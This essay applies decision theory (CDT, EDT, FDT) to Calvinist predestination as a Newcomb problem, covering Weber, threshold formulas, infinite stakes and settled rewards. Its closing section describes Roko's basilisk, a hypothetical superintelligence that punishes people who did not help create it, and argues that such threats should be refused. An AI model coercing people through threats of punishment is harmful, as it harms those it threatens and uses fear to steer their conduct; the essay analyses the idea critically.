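Several writers have noticed the parallel between predestination and Newcomb's problem. According to one of Bertram's readers, Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* mentions the American theologian Jonathan Edwards's struggle with predestination, and Michael Resnik used the Calvinist example in a 1987 textbook. Norkus connected it with Weber in 1999, and *Newcomb's Problem and Backward Causality* (Suzuki, 2000) made the same connection a year later. Bertram thought of it while reading a dissertation, then found that Norkus had already made the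 connection. The introduction to Ahmed's 2014 book has a section on predestination. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if he were a Calvinist, he would live a life of sin if and only if he would take both boxes.

RealClearReligion's *The Enduring Value of Weber's Protestant Ethic* (2025) describes how scholars still dispute Weber's historical account. Palombaro (2017), in *The Assurance Debate in Max Weber*, denies that Calvinism itself ever expressed anxiety about salvation. Trivellato, in *Economic History of Preindustrial Europe*, values Weber's questions but finds some or most of his answers unsatisfactory.

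Even if Weber was right, his Calvinists may not have been following evidential reasoning. Hard work relieved their fears, and respectable conduct helped get them admitted to Communion. Piety *caused* both benefits, so a follower of CDT might have lived the same way. Howell thinks such motives can't explain sincere piety, because people could satisfy them by deceiving themselves or their neighbours. But a believer who knew she was pretending would get little reassurance from it. Many Calvinists also thought they existed to glorify God, and someone who prefers a pious life for its own sake doesn't face a Newcomb problem.

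Some experimental evidence suggests that people try to produce good signs. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked participants to hold a hand in freezing water for as long as they could bear it, then told them that there are two types of heart, one of which leads to a longer life. Some participants heard that people with the healthy type can stand *more* pain after exercise, and others heard that they can stand less. After exercising, those who had been told "more" kept their hands in the water longer than before and said they must have the healthy type. Tversky thought that pious Calvinists made the same mistake. But the participants may also have wanted to impress the experimenters, which they *could* do by holding on.

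### Three ways God might decide

Whether piety can improve a person's prospects depends on how God decides who goes to heaven, and Christians have disagreed about this.

If God judges people on what they did after they have lived, heaven is an ordinary incentive, like a good mark for a student who revises. Conduct affects the outcome, so the dominance argument fails and all three decision theories favour piety if heaven is worth the sacrifice.

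God might instead decide before people are born, but choose those he foresees will live well. Howell describes election this way, which makes the Calvinist's choice a true Newcomb problem. CDT favours pleasure because her conduct comes too late to influence the decision. EDT favours piety because it is a sign of election. FDT also favours piety, because God's forecast depends on what her way of deciding would lead her to do.

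But strict Calvinists rejected this view, which is closer to the rival Arminian theology. The Westminster Confession of 1647, which Weber quotes, states that God chose the elect "without any foresight of faith or good works". God then renews their wills and makes them good. Election therefore causes both good conduct and a place in heaven, just as the gene in the smoking lesion case causes both smoking and cancer. CDT favours pleasure, and FDT does too, because God didn't consider how she would choose. EDT favours piety unless the tickle defence works.

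| How God decides | Closest parallel | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges people after they have lived | Revising for an exam | Piety | Piety | Piety |
| Chooses people whose good conduct he foresees | Newcomb's problem | Pleasure | Piety | Piety |
| Chooses people unconditionally, then makes them good | Smoking lesion | Pleasure | Piety, unless the tickle defence works | Pleasure |

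These verdicts are for someone who is certain how God decides and cares only about pleasure, heaven and hell.

Judging and foreseeing are harder to tell apart if God doesn't need to predict anything. One of Bertram's readers asked whether a timeless God might simply see how each person lives. A person's conduct could then help to explain a decision God made before she was born, and CDT might favour piety. Suzuki argues that when the Predictor is perfect, the main question is whether causes can work backward as well as forward, and that logic alone can't settle what to choose. A causal theorist can still accept perfect foreknowledge without backward causes, as long as God works out the future from the present instead of observing it.

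### If election causes the reasoning too

One of Alexander's readers objected that unconditional election is exactly like the smoking lesion, so a Calvinist should enjoy herself. Alexander replied that in the smoking case, the gene only gives people a craving, which they can notice before they decide. But if God determines the wills of the elect, he determines their whole decision, including what they make of arguments like this one.

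Alexander imagined a trillion Calvinists who had considered both sides of this debate. Everyone persuaded to live piously went to heaven, and everyone persuaded to sin went to hell. He thought a person who knew this would be foolish to expect to be the first exception.

This is a good reply to the tickle defence, because Calvin's theology leaves little room for an inner sign like the craving. According to Weber, Calvin thought the damned could have all the religious feelings of the elect, except for a trusting faith that lasts to the end. Believers therefore looked to their conduct for evidence their feelings couldn't give them. So EDT favours piety even for someone who knows her own desires well.

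A causal theorist needn't be persuaded, because if election causes people to find one argument convincing, finding it convincing is just one more sign of election. Neal takes the same view of his smoking case, where the lesion affects people's choices through their decision theories.

FDT's verdict is less certain. To make someone pious through her own reasoning, God would presumably have to know where that reasoning leads. If he gave the elect minds that he had worked out would choose piety, his choice of which mind to give her depended on what that mind would decide, and FDT might favour piety after all. If he instead overrides people's natural inclinations, nothing depends on the output of her decision procedure, and FDT favours pleasure. The Westminster Confession doesn't describe the mechanism in enough detail to settle this.

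Alexander accepted that he would choose sin if God rejected people who were virtuous for any reason other than their natural disposition. Calvinist doctrine came close to that condition, since it held that only the elect could do truly good works and that other people's works only appeared good. A person who behaves well to produce evidence of election may therefore show only that she wants to be saved.

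Some people think it makes no sense to ask what she should do if God has already determined her will. Alexander compared her situation to getting out of bed in a deterministic universe. The state of the early universe may have settled whether he will get up tomorrow, but he will still have to decide.

### Very large stakes

The threshold formula shows how strong a sign piety must be for EDT to favour it. Let *x* be the value of a lifetime of sinful pleasure, and let *z* be how much better heaven is than hell. EDT favours piety if

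P(heaven | piety) − P(heaven | pleasure) > *x*/*z*

The larger the gap between heaven and hell, the smaller this difference needs to be.

| How many times larger *z* is than *x* | Smallest difference in the chance of heaven |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 percentage points |

The first row is Howell's version of the boxes, with $50,000 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other. EDT favours one-boxing there only if the Predictor is right more than 52.5 per cent of the time. With heaven and hell at stake, almost any correlation between piety and salvation is enough. Suppose that 99 per cent of pious people and 99.5 per cent of pleasure-seekers go to hell. The difference is half a percentage point, so if *z* is 1,000 times *x*, EDT favours piety by the equivalent of four lifetimes of pleasure.

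Large stakes also make it harder for a follower of CDT to choose pleasure. She may be fairly sure that God has already decided, but suspect that the Catholics are right and that her conduct makes a difference. Let *c* be her credence that piety would get her into heaven and pleasure would send her to hell, and let *d* be her credence that the reverse is true, perhaps because God dislikes people who are good out of self-interest. CDT favours piety if

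(*c* − *d*) × *z* > *x*

If heaven is better than hell by a million lifetimes of pleasure, *c* need only exceed *d* by more than one in a million. CDT and EDT then disagree only for a believer who is almost certain that her conduct doesn't affect her fate. Few people are that certain of their theology, so in practice the two theories would usually agree.

If heaven is infinitely good, *x*/*z* seems to become zero, and the slightest correlation should be enough to justify piety, but expected values can no longer show this. Any chance of an infinite reward has an infinite expected value, so a life with a 90 per cent chance of heaven has the same expected value as one with a 1 per cent chance, or as a plan to be pious only if a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. If hell is infinitely bad too, the expected value of a life with some chance of each is undefined, because infinity minus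 infinity is undefined.

One remedy is to compare the chances of heaven first and consider pleasure only to break a tie. EDT then favours piety if piety is even slightly better evidence that one will go to heaven. CDT favours pleasure only if piety has exactly no effect on the chance of heaven. A serious drawback is that someone who adopts this remedy must give up any amount of earthly happiness for the tiniest improvement in her chances, even one promised by a religion she thinks is almost certainly false.

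Infinite stakes also weaken the dominance argument. If heaven is infinitely good, adding earthly pleasure to it doesn't make the total larger, so Jacob has nothing to regret when he gets there. Earthly pleasure still leaves the damned better off, unless hell is infinitely bad. If hell is infinitely bad too, neither way of living is better in either column of the table, so dominance no longer favours sin.

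### Can a settled reward be an incentive?

Whether a pre-reward, in Lewis's sense, can influence someone depends on her decision theory and on what she knows.

| When she chooses how to live | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After the forecast, without knowing the outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
| After learning that she has the reward | No | No | Yes |

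In the table, the reward depends on a forecast of her conduct. If God instead chose the elect unconditionally, heaven can't be an incentive under CDT, and it can be an incentive under EDT only if conduct is still evidence of election.

God's forecast came before anyone was born, so nobody is ever in the position described in the first row. If an angel told an evidential theorist that she was among the elect, and she believed it completely, heaven would give her no further reason to be good. The pastors' advice is therefore risky, because a Calvinist who became absolutely certain of her election could relax, although if her confidence rested on her good conduct, she would start to lose that confidence once she relaxed. A follower of FDT would stay pious even after hearing from the angel, just as she leaves the $1,000 when she can see the million.

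One advantage of a pre-reward over a promise is that nobody has to trust someone else to pay later. The stranded driver's rescuer needs that trust, but the Predictor has already put the money in the box or left it out. The chooser only has to believe that the Predictor followed its rule and is good at forecasting.

People can also have ordinary causal reasons to work for something they think is inevitable. One of Bertram's readers recalled that the historian Christopher Hill had compared Calvinists with Marxists who believe that history guarantees a revolution. The Marxist wants to live in a world where people like him take part in the struggle. But his efforts also help bring about the revolution, even if history has settled that he will make them, whereas a Calvinist's good works don't help bring about her election.

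For CDT and EDT, a settled reward has the same effect as a settled punishment if the gap between heaven and hell is the same, because only that gap appears in the threshold formula.

FDT can treat them differently, as it does in the hitchhiker and blackmail cases. Its followers keep useful bargains and refuse to give in to threats, because people who can predict this are more likely to make them offers and less likely to threaten them.

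Whether hell counts as a threat of this kind depends on why God sends people there. Weber reports that John Milton said such a God would never command his respect, even if he went to hell for it. Refusing respect might be a sensible policy against a God who threatened people only because he expected them to obey. But according to the Westminster Confession, God condemns people to display his justice. He wouldn't spare Milton just because the threat had failed, so Milton, like Parfit's threat-ignorer, would be relying on a policy that can't help him. Milton might still refuse for moral reasons, but then he cares about something besides his own fate.

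### Alexander's essay and Roko's basilisk

Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day essay, describes how something like a God who rewards good conduct could arise without any religion. It relies on *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate simulate each other, see what deal the other would accept, and keep to it. In the essay, civilisations in many universes build superintelligences, machines far more intelligent than people. The machines work out what the others want and agree to merge their goals. The resulting being tries to do the most good for everyone, as utilitarians think people should.

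This being can't reach into our universe, but it can simulate what happens here. When someone dies, it could continue her life in a simulation and treat her according to how she had behaved. The reward would come after her conduct, as in an ordinary judgement. But her conduct would have no physical effect on the being, so under CDT the reward wouldn't be a reason to behave well unless she thought she might already be inside the simulation. Under EDT and FDT, it could be a reason if she believed the story.

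The story requires many things to be true, including that other universes exist, that the machines in them would agree, and that a simulation could continue a dead person's consciousness. One reader thought the last idea gave consciousness too much mystical power. Believing the story would do little harm, though, because the being asks only that people be good.

Alexander compared his idea to Roko's basilisk, a more sinister thought experiment that Roko Mijic posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. Mijic suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might one day punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. The punishment couldn't change the past, but people who foresaw it might help to build the superintelligence out of fear. Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum, removed the post and banned discussion of the subject for five years. He didn't accept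 the argument, but he worried that people would become obsessed with it and that another version might work.

The basilisk reverses the roles in Newcomb's problem. Living people try to predict the machine, which chooses whether to punish them after they have already helped or failed to help. Punishment would use up resources without changing what they did, so Yudkowsky argued that the machine would have no incentive to carry it out. This reasoning is straightforward under CDT. Under FDT, the machine might have a reason to punish people if their predictions depended closely on its decision. But nobody today knows enough about any particular future machine to predict it in this way, so people's fears would be much the same whatever it decided.

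The main reason to refuse such a threat is the same as for blackmail, because the machine would have no reason to threaten people who would refuse. This would apply even if the machine could carry out the threat. Refusing protects people better here than it protected Milton, because the machine would be punishing them only to get their help. Anyone still worried can also imagine an equally plausible machine that punishes people for helping to build the first one. In the formula for large stakes, *c* and *d* are then about equal, and the size of the punishment makes no difference.
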